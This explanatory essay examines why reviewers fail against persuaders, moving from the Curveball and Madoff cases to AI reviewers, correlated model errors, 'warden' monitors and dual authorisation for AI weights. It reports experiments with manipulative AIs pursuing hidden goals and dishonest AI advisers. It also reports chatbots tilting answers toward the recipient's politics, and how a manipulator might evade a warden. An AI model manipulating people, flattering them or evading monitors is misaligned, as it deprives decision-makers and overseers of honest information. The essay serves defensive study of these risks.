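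After the invasion, American troops found two trailers that seemed to match Curveball's description. Officials showed him photographs of them, and he pointed out components that he said resembled those in the laboratories he had described. The physical evidence meant to corroborate his account therefore relied partly on his own word. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen.

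Interviews and travel records disproved the rest. Curveball's former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began. He had also been outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

Before the war, most of these witnesses were inside Iraq and out of reach. Even with more scepticism, the agencies could not have established whether the laboratories existed, but they could have said that they did not know. The commission's criticism is fair because it faults them only for not telling policymakers in the estimate that the claim rested almost entirely on one man whom American intelligence had been unable to question.

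### Madoff and the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, could have checked Bernard Madoff's claims with a phone call. Madoff told clients that he was trading shares and options for them, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. The ABA Journal put the scheme's size at $65 billion.

*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), by the SEC's inspector general, reports that the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and his confession in December 2008. One, which arrived in three versions, listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". SEC staff conducted three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's investment business, but never confirmed his trades with an independent party. The table shows how close they came to doing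 so.

| Inquiry | Independent evidence | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Records of the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which tracks who holds securities | Obtained the records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| 2004 examination, Washington | Trading data from the NASD, the industry's own regulator | Drafted a request but never sent it |
| 2005 examination, New York | The institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that his account showed no activity, but did not follow up |
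| 2006 investigation | NASD data on his options | Learned that he held none on the date in question, but did not follow up |
| 2006 investigation | His supposed trading partners in Europe | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |
| 2006 investigation | His account at DTC | Took the account number from him but never checked it |

Madoff gave investigators the DTC account number when he testified in 2006. He expected them to call on Monday morning and told the inspector general's office that he had thought it was "the end, game over".

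The examiners stopped short for ordinary reasons. Those in Washington said the NASD data would take too long to review. In New York, the assistant director who learned that the account was inactive did not tell the examiners. Both teams were inexperienced and focused on front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders. The 2006 investigation mostly concerned whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and what his investors' funds disclosed. Officials could work hard on any of these questions without checking whether the trades had happened.

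When staff caught Madoff in a contradiction, they often asked him to explain it and then accepted answers that were hard to believe. He told one examination team about the other, which had been working on nearly the same questions from a different office. Using two teams did not give the SEC a second source, because both were mainly questioning Madoff and reading his records. A senior SEC examiner quoted by Insurance Journal (2009) pointed out that somebody who is stealing money will not hesitate to create false records.

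The staff were less receptive to people who disagreed with Madoff. Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst, complained repeatedly. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, the New York office decided not to investigate one day after it received his 2001 submission. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that a branch chief took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and would not even pick up his thick file on Madoff. Staff seem to have judged the two men partly by their manner. That favours a persuader, because a good manner is easier to prepare than matching records at DTC.

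Kotz found no evidence that friendship, money or senior officials had influenced the inquiries. The staff seem to have been honest, but their failure still helped Madoff. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined his business. The investors thought they were relying on a regulator's judgment, but that judgment was based on what Madoff had told the examiners.

Some private firms had no power to demand documents but avoided the fraud by comparing Madoff's claims with what they knew of the market. Staff at one firm used public figures, a source independent of Madoff, to work out that too few options traded on the exchange to account for the volume he reported, and that he could hardly have found partners to trade with privately.

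Consultants for the inspector general repeated parts of the examinations with data from outside Madoff's firm, to test whether such data would have exposed the fraud, which is easy to assume in hindsight. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) reports their conclusion that comparing trading volumes would have revealed a serious discrepancy, and that further inquiry would probably have exposed at least the fictitious trades.

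### Giving one reviewer separate access

In both cases, most reviewers asked whether the story was plausible, and a good liar can pass that test about as often as an honest person. Suppose a plausibility review passes 90% of true accounts and 80% of carefully prepared false ones. If an account starts with an even chance of being true, one pass raises the chance to about 53%, and three passes raise it to only 59%, even if the reviewers judge independently. One check that the liar can't prepare for, such as a call to the real chief executive, raises it much more. If an outside record matches 95% of true accounts and 5% of false ones, a single match raises the chance from even to 95%.

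The remedy is to have at least one reviewer independently choose a source and get the evidence directly from it. The 1992 examiners sought the right records but let Madoff deliver them, which gave him a chance to alter or invent them.

Such a check can work on a sample. The SEC's inspector general recommended that examiners confirm a sample of trades with an outside party, and the examination office accepted the recommendation. If every trade is fictitious, checking one is enough to expose the fraud. If one in ten is fictitious, a random sample of 20 will include at least one fictitious trade about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The reviewer must choose the sample, because a fraudster who chooses it will pick genuine trades.

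Reviewers can have access to outside evidence and still fail to act on it, as when the New York office learned that Madoff's account was inactive and the CIA's analysts saw the wall. An institution can make such results harder to explain away by writing down beforehand what the record should show if the claim is true. A mismatch should then keep the case open until someone resolves it with further outside evidence. It should not count as proof of fraud, because an inactive account could mean that the firm cleared its trades elsewhere. But the reviewer has to confirm that with the other institution rather than with the person under examination.

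Reviewers may also hesitate to contact outside sources. The inspector general's consultants found that examiners never contacted Madoff's clients, perhaps for fear of disrupting his business, and that one team thought it might face legal liability if it contacted the funds that invested with him. These fears had some basis, since a regulator's call can damage an honest firm. Requiring a few outside confirmations in every examination of this kind would make such calls routine.

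When reviewers can't get separate access to a source, as was largely the case with Curveball, they can at least count original sources instead of reports. Powell would have had a much better idea of the evidence if the summary had read "one informant, whom we have not met, and three single reports" instead of "multiple sources". The count and any later warning have to stay attached to the claim as others reuse it. Defense HUMINT sent out its notice about the known fabricator separately from his report, so analysts had to remember that the two belonged together.

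A team assigned to argue against the consensus is a weaker substitute. The commission favours such teams, provided they are "licensed to be troublesome", but calls them an incomplete solution. Such a team might have made the analysts take the wall seriously. But a critic with the same file as everyone else can only point out that the evidence is thin, and may lose the argument to a colleague who knows the file better, as happened in December 2002.

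### What officials are known to do with chatbots

Reviewers who use the same AI model may not think of it as a shared source. A policy adviser might draft a proposal with a chatbot's help. A lawyer might then ask the same chatbot about the legal risks, a budget officer about the costs, and the minister's office for a summary. If the chatbot leaves out the same important objection each time, all four may miss it.

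There is good evidence that officials use chatbots for this kind of work. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, looks at Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It reports that a British government tool called Redbox had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because departments could use commercial products instead. The Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 civil servants, while the Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini. These differences give some protection when one department reviews another's proposal, but a proposal's author and its first reviewers usually work in the same department, so they probably use the same product.

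Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, mainly Claude, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements could be true if the ministry counts this use as private, but then a chatbot could influence a minister's decisions without leaving anything in the official record for a reviewer to examine.

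Much less is known about what officials ask chatbots. The British government released seven prompts that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had given a chatbot, including ones asking for a definition of digital inclusion and for podcasts he might appear on. It rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious". The seven simple prompts don't show that a chatbot shaped a policy, or how other officials use one.

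The nearest thing to a known case is the list of tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the numbers, and found that several chatbots suggested the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch admits that the link is unprovable. The formula is simple enough for an official to have thought of it without help. The agreement between chatbots still matters, because an official who checked one chatbot's answer with another might have taken a common shortcut for a sound method. (AI models often make the same mistakes.)

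AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests with prompts like those officials might write. In one, the researchers asked a chatbot which policy the evidence most strongly supported, and changed only the politician who would receive the answer. Switching between a centre-left and a centre-right politician reversed the chatbot's conclusion, although the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. This did not happen in every test, and the researchers did not try to measure how often it happens.

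Some government guidance tells officials to include this kind of context in their prompts. Officials briefing the same minister would then all name that minister, and the chatbot might tilt its answers to each of them toward the minister's known preference. If the officials compared notes and found that they agreed, they could mistake that preference for a finding about the evidence.

### What could go wrong

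AlgorithmWatch warns that apparent consensus among officials may only mean that they gave chatbots similar prompts and got similar answers. That is a reasonable inference from how the tools behave, but nobody has yet documented a government decision that failed because its reviewers shared a chatbot. The risk also depends on how officials use the chatbot. An official who asks whether a proposal is legal and copies the answer has no independent source, but would gain one by asking the chatbot to find the relevant law and then reading it.

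A persuader would have more to gain from influencing a chatbot that many reviewers share than from influencing any single reviewer. In Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?*, a report on a panel discussion in early 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicts that any AI system that makes recommendations to a government "will be hacked". He says Russian attacks on AI training data are already happening, and the article describes attempts to influence chatbots' answers by flooding the internet with propaganda.

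Those attempts are already a problem, but an attempt to influence a chatbot is not evidence that any official's advice changed, let alone a decision. Schneier's larger prediction is still a forecast, but it is plausible because governments already break into each other's databases and electricity grids, and an adviser that many officials trust would be a more useful target than most databases.

Another panellist, the former White House adviser Carmem Domingues, warned that a foreign adversary could buy advertising from the company that runs a chatbot instead of breaking into its systems, and users might never learn whether the money had affected the answers. Schneier guesses that governments will use their own AI systems for sensitive work, and points to a publicly built Swiss model as an early example. A public model would reduce advertisers' influence and might keep official data in the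 country. But if every department used the same model, a single mistake or successful attack could affect all of them, so each department's reviewers would still need facts from other sources.

### Reviewing without the shared assistant

Helming and Marsh's June 2026 guidelines, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, advise officials to treat similar chatbot-assisted answers as "shared influence", not consensus. They recommend making one named person responsible for how a chatbot affects a piece of work, and having another check a short record of what the first person accepted, changed or challenged. To guard against rubber-stamping, the checker should send the work back if the record shows no real challenge.

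In their example, two officials are drafting advice on traffic congestion. Before opening the chatbot, one of them uses the department's existing files to list the groups affected and what each would want. They label anything they add later, so their manager can see how the chatbot changed their view of the problem. This takes little effort and is useful because people quickly forget which ideas were theirs.

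Some of the other steps are less independent than they seem. The officials vary their prompts, ask the chatbot to criticise its own suggestions and consider comparing several chatbots. Varying the prompt can expose an answer that depends on the prompt's wording, like the one that changed with the politician's party, but it won't reveal a fact that the chatbot omits under every wording. Asking the chatbot to defend or attack its own answer is a little like asking Madoff about his contradictions, because the reply comes from the source being checked. The guidelines also recommend outside experts, databases and ordinary literature searches, and the two officials send a key statistic to the department's analysts. These steps bring in separate evidence, provided that the experts and analysts don't ask the same chatbot.

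The manager has a similar problem. A record of prompts and changes shows how carefully the officials worked, but it came from them and covers only what they thought to ask. For an expensive or irreversible decision, at least one reviewer should start with the original documents and data rather than the shared assistant's summary. That reviewer should also speak to someone the decision would affect. The SEC's consultants thought Madoff's clients could have corrected what he told examiners about their accounts, but nobody had asked them.

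Having one reviewer work from the original documents without AI takes longer, and that reviewer will miss some things AI would have found. The other reviewers can still use AI, since the purpose is to keep everyone's mistakes from having the same cause. Institutions can check whether the separate review is worth these drawbacks with test cases in which the shared summary omits a decisive fact that is in the original documents. If only the separate reviewer ever finds the fact, the other reviewers' signatures add little. If the separate reviewer misses it too, that reviewer needs more time or better access to the documents.

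## AI systems as reviewers

Institutions can also use an AI system as a reviewer in its own right. It won't grow careless after fifty requests, as Anthropic's human testers did, and it has no boss who will resent it for holding up a deal. But a persuader can exploit more than fatigue and fear, and an AI reviewer, like a human one, still has to change its answer when someone gives it a good reason. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, describe the same difficulty for AI judges in court, which should respond to arguments without always siding with the more skilful advocate.

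AI reviewers can be too easy to persuade. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 AI judges on mathematics problems, and all of them tended to inflate marks for wrong solutions that included persuasive language. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Smith, Guo and colleagues found that persuasion raised AI overseers' approval rate by 18 to 19 percentage points across three oversight settings.

### Three doctors in one sentence

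Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave three models 308 questions similar in difficulty to those in American medical licensing exams. Each question described a patient and offered five answers. When a model answered correctly, the researchers told it, without giving reasons, that one doctor, three doctors or the hospital's review committee disagreed. Only some of the messages to GPT-4o named a specific wrong answer. The results for the other two models come from messages that named none. The table shows how often each model gave up its correct answer for a wrong one.

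| Who disagreed | GPT-4o, wrong answer named | GPT-4o, none named | Qwen3.7-plus, none named | Claude Sonnet 5, none named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 1.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Three doctors | 22.0% | 9.7% | 28.5% | 39.8% |
| Review committee | 24.1% | 29.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate of the three models when working alone, but it gave way to three doctors most often, so greater accuracy does not necessarily make a model harder to sway.

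Giving way can be reasonable. The models got between 19% and 29% of the questions wrong on their own, so they would have had good reason to reconsider if three real doctors had studied a case separately and all disagreed with them. But the models had only a sentence mentioning the doctors, and no evidence that they existed. To sway an AI reviewer, a persuader might only have to write that three colleagues agree, whereas the fraudsters who deceived Arup had to fake a face for each colleague on the call.

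Adding another unsupported sentence, which said that the current clinical guideline supported the model's original answer, almost removed the effect. GPT-4o then gave up at most 1.3% of its correct answers, Qwen3.7-plus at most 0.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 none. The models' readiness to believe this sentence is not reassuring, because none of them checked that the guideline existed. The researchers cited guidelines only in support of correct answers, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a persuader invented one to support a wrong answer.

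An institution can avoid relying on the requester to tell the AI reviewer who supports a request or what the relevant rule says. Its software can delete any statement about who supports the request and insert the approvals from its own records. It can also give the reviewer the text of the rule.

### Rank, reasons and repetition

Although an AI reviewer has no career to protect, it may still defer to rank. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 5.9% of the time when Zhu and colleagues attributed it to a medical student, and 16.7% of the time when they attributed it to a specialist. A claimed track record had a similar effect. GPT-4o gave up 3.1% of its correct answers with no information about the doctor's record, but 12.0% when the researchers said, without showing it the cases, that the doctor had been right and the model wrong in all of the last nine.

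Explanations swayed GPT-4o much more than the doctor's rank did. A bare statement that another answer was correct overturned 1.2% of its correct answers, while the same statement with a plausible but invented explanation overturned 31.2%. GPT-4o had written the invented explanations itself, so a stronger persuader might overturn more. True explanations corrected 93.5% of the model's mistakes, compared with 19.6% when the doctor gave the right answer without explaining it. An institution that stopped requesters from giving reasons would therefore also prevent many honest corrections.

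An AI reviewer's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has misled it. In one test, researchers gave GPT-4o cases they presented as high-risk, along with an opinion from a doctor said to have a perfect record. When the researchers put confidence in the evidence at 95%, GPT-4o's own confidence averaged 91.5 out of 100 for its wrong answers and 92.0 for its right ones. When they put it at 55% or 70%, the gap widened to only three to five points.

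Repeated disagreement can change an AI reviewer's answer, even though an AI doesn't get tired. In one study, researchers told GPT-4o ten times in a row that they disagreed, without adding any information. It changed its answer at least once in 22.7% of cases, typically after four or five rounds, and finished on a wrong answer in about 13%. An institution can prevent this by having the AI reviewer answer once and reopening the case only for new evidence.

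These were exam questions, and the most detailed results are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Suttle and Lillis cite research suggesting that larger models and those that reason before answering are harder to persuade, but the results for Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that the problem persists in newer models.

An author's rank may matter less when nobody is arguing with the reviewer. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) had two models write nearly 10,000 reviews of scientific papers, and the authors' identity made almost no difference to the scores. However, the models found only a small fraction of 145 planted errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the paper roughly doubled the number they found. This instruction is easy to add, so any institution with an AI reviewer should try it, but it should measure the result with planted errors of its own.

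### One model that listens to five others

An institution might have one model consult several others before deciding. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested this arrangement with five advisers, some of which were secretly instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often two of the deciding models correctly answered questions about short passages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Only some passages contained the answer. For the rest, the correct response was that the answer could not be determined.

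| Dishonest advisers out of five | GPT-4o, answer not in passage | o4-mini, answer not in passage | GPT-4o, answer in passage | o4-mini, answer in passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | 88% | 67% | 79% | 88% |
| 4 | 47% | 55% | 60% | 83% |
| 5 | 24% | 28% | 52% | 72% |

Two dishonest advisers made almost no difference, but accuracy fell sharply once dishonest advisers formed a majority. When the passage contained the answer, OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons through a problem before answering, resisted a dishonest majority clearly better than GPT-4o. When the passage didn't contain the answer, o4-mini did much worse than GPT-4o against three dishonest advisers and slightly better against four or five, and both models usually gave in to five. This matters for approvals because a reviewer often has to say that the file doesn't settle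 the question, and the models abandoned that kind of answer more readily than answers the passage contained.

A single dishonest adviser could do more damage by writing more. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small model, fell by about ten points on passages that contained the answer when the adviser's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. Length limits that would slow an AI persuader down against people may therefore also help AI reviewers.

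Style had a less consistent effect. Three dishonest advisers who claimed expertise, set out formal evidence or appealed to emotion lowered the same model's score by up to seven more points on passages without the answer, but lowered it no further on passages that contained the answer. An even smaller model from the same family did no worse with these advisers. Ko and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more sensitive to rhetoric, but two models from one family are weak evidence for that.

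The set-up probably made the deciding models look more compliant than they would otherwise be, because they were instructed to choose an answer based on what the other models had written and not to explain their choice. The models are also old now. Even so, it would be safer for each AI reviewer to work from the original file and record its verdict before it sees any other reviewer's.

### Committees of models

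Separate votes stop one model from following another, but they don't help if the models make the same mistakes. In *SoK*, a study of markets where AI agents pay one another for work, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had models judge answers to 120 requests. Human raters had already scored these answers, and 72 fell below the mark for approval. The researchers combined the votes of eight small models in 624 ways, varying the models included, the voting rule and how strictly they treated badly formatted votes.

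Used alone, the models approved between 19 and 67 of the 72 bad answers. Committees of seven that decided by majority approved between 42 and 50. The median number of bad answers approved was 44 or 45 at every committee size from one to seven. A larger committee therefore protected against choosing the worst model, but an institution that can test the models first would approve fewer bad answers by using the best one alone. However, that model also failed to approve 19 of the 48 good answers.

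Weak individual reviewers could also explain the result, alongside shared mistakes. Five of the eight models approved more than half of the bad answers, and a majority vote increases the error rate when most reviewers are usually wrong. If seven independent reviewers each passed 61% of bad answers, a majority of them would pass about 73%. Sun and colleagues point out that their results don't separate the effect of weak reviewers from the effect of shared mistakes.

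Qwen3.5 9B wrongly approved 19 answers by itself. Requiring Gemma 4 E4B to approve as well reduced the number to 17, but only because Gemma gave no usable vote on the other two. Gemma approved all of the remaining 17, so its judgement caught none of Qwen's errors. Requiring a third model to agree as well reduced the wrong approvals to 13, but more good answers were refused or left undecided. When any two of the three models could decide, wrong approvals rose to 34.

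These models were judging ordinary answers, and no one was trying to fool them. Someone who knew which models were on the committee could look for an argument that persuaded all of them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale, comparing 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In another set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

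Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying a second AI reviewer from another company is still sensible, but it may help less as models improve.

However, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who both got a question wrong would probably also pick the same answer more than a third of the time, the rate expected from random choice. Kim and colleagues did not test people on the same questions, so their figures don't show that two AI reviewers share more mistakes than two human reviewers.

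Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another's work, because the checker misses the errors it would have made itself. In one study, models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Honest requesters can suffer too. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' choices had been independent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. But if one AI reviewer wrongly refuses someone, the next may refuse them for the same reason.

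### A warden for the person deciding

An AI can also protect a decision without having a vote. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests a design for someone making a decision while talking to an AI that may be working against them. A second model, the warden, reads the conversation and, after each message from the first AI, either stays silent or sends the person a private note of two or three sentences, with a warning and one concrete thing to do. The warden doesn't see the first AI's private reasoning and can't block its messages or speak to it, and the person still makes the decision.

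The researchers registered their plans in advance and recruited 120 people online. Each participant had four conversations with an AI, about hiring a job candidate, giving a coding assistant access to files, choosing a plan to present to a board, and investing in a fund. In two conversations the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate, and in the other two it gave honest help. The AI with the hidden goal was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

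The AI achieved its hidden goal in 65.4% of conversations without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden reduced the AI's success rate by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file task and 38 in the board task. The rate also fell by 19 points in the hiring task, but that drop could be due to chance.

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden often misclassified a frank discussion of a candidate's weaknesses as an attempt to steer the choice. Some of the wrong decisions did little harm. In the file task, for example, participants who refused to open a whole folder usually offered to send the specific files instead.

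Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. This one prevented about 35 bad decisions per 100 conversations with a manipulative AI and spoiled about nine good decisions per 100 conversations with an honest one. If both errors are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. If only one in 100 is, a bad decision has to be about 24 times as harmful as a spoiled good one for the warden to be worth having. A $20 million wire transfer to a new supplier easily meets that condition, but routine purchases may not.

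The researchers also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which AI models replaced the human participants. Across 14 scenarios, the warden cut the manipulative AI's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, and the honest AI's by 14.8 percentage points. The manipulator succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden no more capable than the model it was protecting, and 10.8% against one as capable as the manipulator. This small difference is encouraging, because an institution may not have a model as capable as the persuader's. In further simulations, the manipulator succeeded 23 points less often when the warden's notes explained the problem than when the warden gave only bare alerts. Nobody has tested this difference on people, so the human experiment can't show whether the advice itself helped or whether knowing about a warden was enough to make participants careful.

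The experiment also left the persuader at a disadvantage, because the published instructions for the manipulative AI don't mention a warden. An AI told about the warden could try to persuade it, since the warden reads everything the AI writes, or could avoid the tactics that set it off. The warden's instructions tell it to look for false urgency, appeals to guilt, growing pressure and suspicious claims. A calm, polite request supported by a forged contract would give the warden little to flag, because it has no records to check the contract against. A warden therefore suits an approver who already has reliable facts and might be talked out of them, but it is a poor substitute for calling the supplier to verify a request.

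### How people and AI might fail differently

A human and an AI reviewer are useful together if the requests that fool one tend not to fool the other, and there are good reasons to expect some difference. A persuader may be able to rehearse against a copy of the AI reviewer and use whatever works, which nobody can do with a particular bank clerk. Sun and colleagues gave each of their eight small models 12 of the requests a second time and got the same result every time. An argument that gets past such a model once will probably keep working. Models they reached over the internet were less consistent, and some repeated as few as seven of the 12 results. Predictability also helps the institution, which can rehearse the same way and find the weakness first.

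A few researchers have compared people and AI directly. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how both judged arguments, some of them fallacious, that were labeled as written by a person or an AI. The labels biased people more than models, and the two groups made different kinds of errors. A label is much weaker pressure than a specialist saying that the answer is wrong, which may explain the apparent conflict with the clinical results, where a doctor's title swayed the models.

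Reviewers also differ in what they notice. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), AI models asked about the limitations of cancer studies tended to name the same ones as each other, while human experts named different, complementary ones. A model's answer often combined points from several experts. One AI reviewer could therefore add a good deal to a human team, but a second AI reviewer would add less than another human expert. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) looked at 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and found that people and models shared many concerns. Models complained more often about missing comparisons with earlier methods, while people complained more often about the computing power required.

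Only Wachowiak and colleagues tested people and AI models against the same persuader. The models were harder to manipulate overall, but in three of the four tasks they were manipulated at close to the same rate as people. Any single model behaved too uniformly to predict what a varied group of people would do. The models followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, which is useful as long as the persuader doesn't control the warden.

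These comparisons show how often each kind of reviewer fails, or what each one notices, but not how often both fail on the same request. The closest measurement is Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, in which nobody argued for approval. People did worst on the commands that the automated check had missed, which are the ones an institution would most need them to catch.

No published experiment has measured how many persuasive requests get past both a human and an AI reviewer when each reviews them separately. Until one does, an institution can't assume that the two will catch each other's mistakes just because they work differently. It can make them less likely to fail on the same requests by giving them different evidence. For example, the AI could compare a supplier's request with the company's records while the person telephones the supplier.

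## Checks on high-stakes decisions about AI

A director who must decide whether a new AI model is safe to release has no equivalent of the phone call a clerk can make to check on a supplier, because nearly all the evidence comes from the model or the people who built it. The checks on such decisions resemble a bank's and can fail in the same ways. The approver may lack independent information, real power to refuse, time to examine the evidence, or protection from a persuader who outranks them.

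Nobody has measured how much an AI's persuasion adds to the risk of a decision that undermines human control. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, surveyed eight researchers about persuasion by a scheming AI (one that secretly pursues its own aims). On average, respondents thought it would raise the chance of such a decision by about 20 to 30 percentage points, but they disagreed widely.

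### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires dual authorisation for remote biometric identification, in which software might compare a face on a street camera with a database of faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate.

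The requirement for a second person also has a large exception. EU or national lawmakers can waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum wherever they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, yet the exception isn't limited to emergencies, such as a lone officer looking for an abducted child with no colleague to ask.

The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

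Two checks on a decision may rely on the same evidence. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. Software had matched a poor image from a shop's security video to an old driving-licence photograph of him. A security contractor then picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had seen only the same video, not the theft itself. Face recognition errors are especially hard for a human verifier to catch because the software searches for whoever looks most like the person in the image, so its wrong matches are often lookalikes.

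Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They also need independent evidence. This is a better rule than requiring a second look at the same picture. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires two people to verify a match separately, but the Act's preamble allows one of them to be the system's operator and suggests that an automatic log of their checks could be enough. Such a log would not show whether each person checked independently or had been primed to agree.

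Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, found that the draft Act demanded effective oversight without much guidance on how to achieve it. Laux suggests designing the job on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. One proposed principle is that overseers should justify their decisions. A police force could apply it by having each verifier write down what evidence besides the face connects the suspect to the crime.

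### Two people to reach the weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Someone who copies them can run the system without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy. Access to weights is therefore a natural place to require dual authorisation.

Two-party authorisation for access to model weights is one of more than 100 security controls that Anthropic described when it announced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger these protections, in May 2025, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, lists multi-party approval among the company's protections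 for unreleased weights.

The second engineer can refuse, at least in principle. But engineers have many good reasons to need model weights, so the second engineer should not rely on the first one's account alone. They could check the request against a work plan that someone else wrote before the request was made.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which helps even if both engineers have been fooled. If the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, copying them out would take 100 days, during which somebody could notice. A persuader might try to get the limit raised, so changing it should need at least as many approvals as reaching the weights does. Levy and colleagues similarly want a rule, which nobody can bypass, that more than one person must approve changes to the direction of safety research and to sandboxes,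 the sealed environments in which developers test models.

Shortly before putting its ASL-3 security standard into effect, Anthropic narrowed it so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the model weights. An honest employee whom a persuader has convinced has the same access as a malicious insider, so the standard did not guarantee protection when a persuader convinced someone with this access, the person they would most want to reach. Two-party authorisation may well stop some of these attempts anyway.

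The company can also rewrite the rules that bind its approvers. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Obsolete* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the earlier policy, and that its policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Revising a policy written before anyone had built such models is reasonable, but an approver's power to refuse is weak if the people seeking approval can change the grounds for refusal. Changes to the rules therefore need their own approvers and a delay before they apply to a model awaiting release.

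### Whether persuasion counts as a danger

AI developers publish frameworks listing the dangers they test for before releasing a model. If persuasion isn't on the list, they may release a model without anyone having to approve its ability to persuade people.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. A model meets the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company said the addition applied its research on how generative AI manipulates people. It was still measuring the problem in 2026.

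OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes the first framework, which tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. A model that scored above "medium" on any of these after safeguards could not be released. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

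These criteria make some sense for public opinion, which usually shifts slowly and can shift back. They may fit an approver's decision better, since an official who has been persuaded to release a model's weights can't take them back.

OpenAI's documents covered manipulation again in 2026, but in a weaker form. The company's Frontier Governance Framework lists manipulation as a systemic risk and describes the approach to it as "exploratory". It sets three tiers of danger each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for influence campaigns, which leave patterns across many accounts, but such monitoring would do little to protect an approver inside OpenAI from manipulation while they decide whether to release the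 model.

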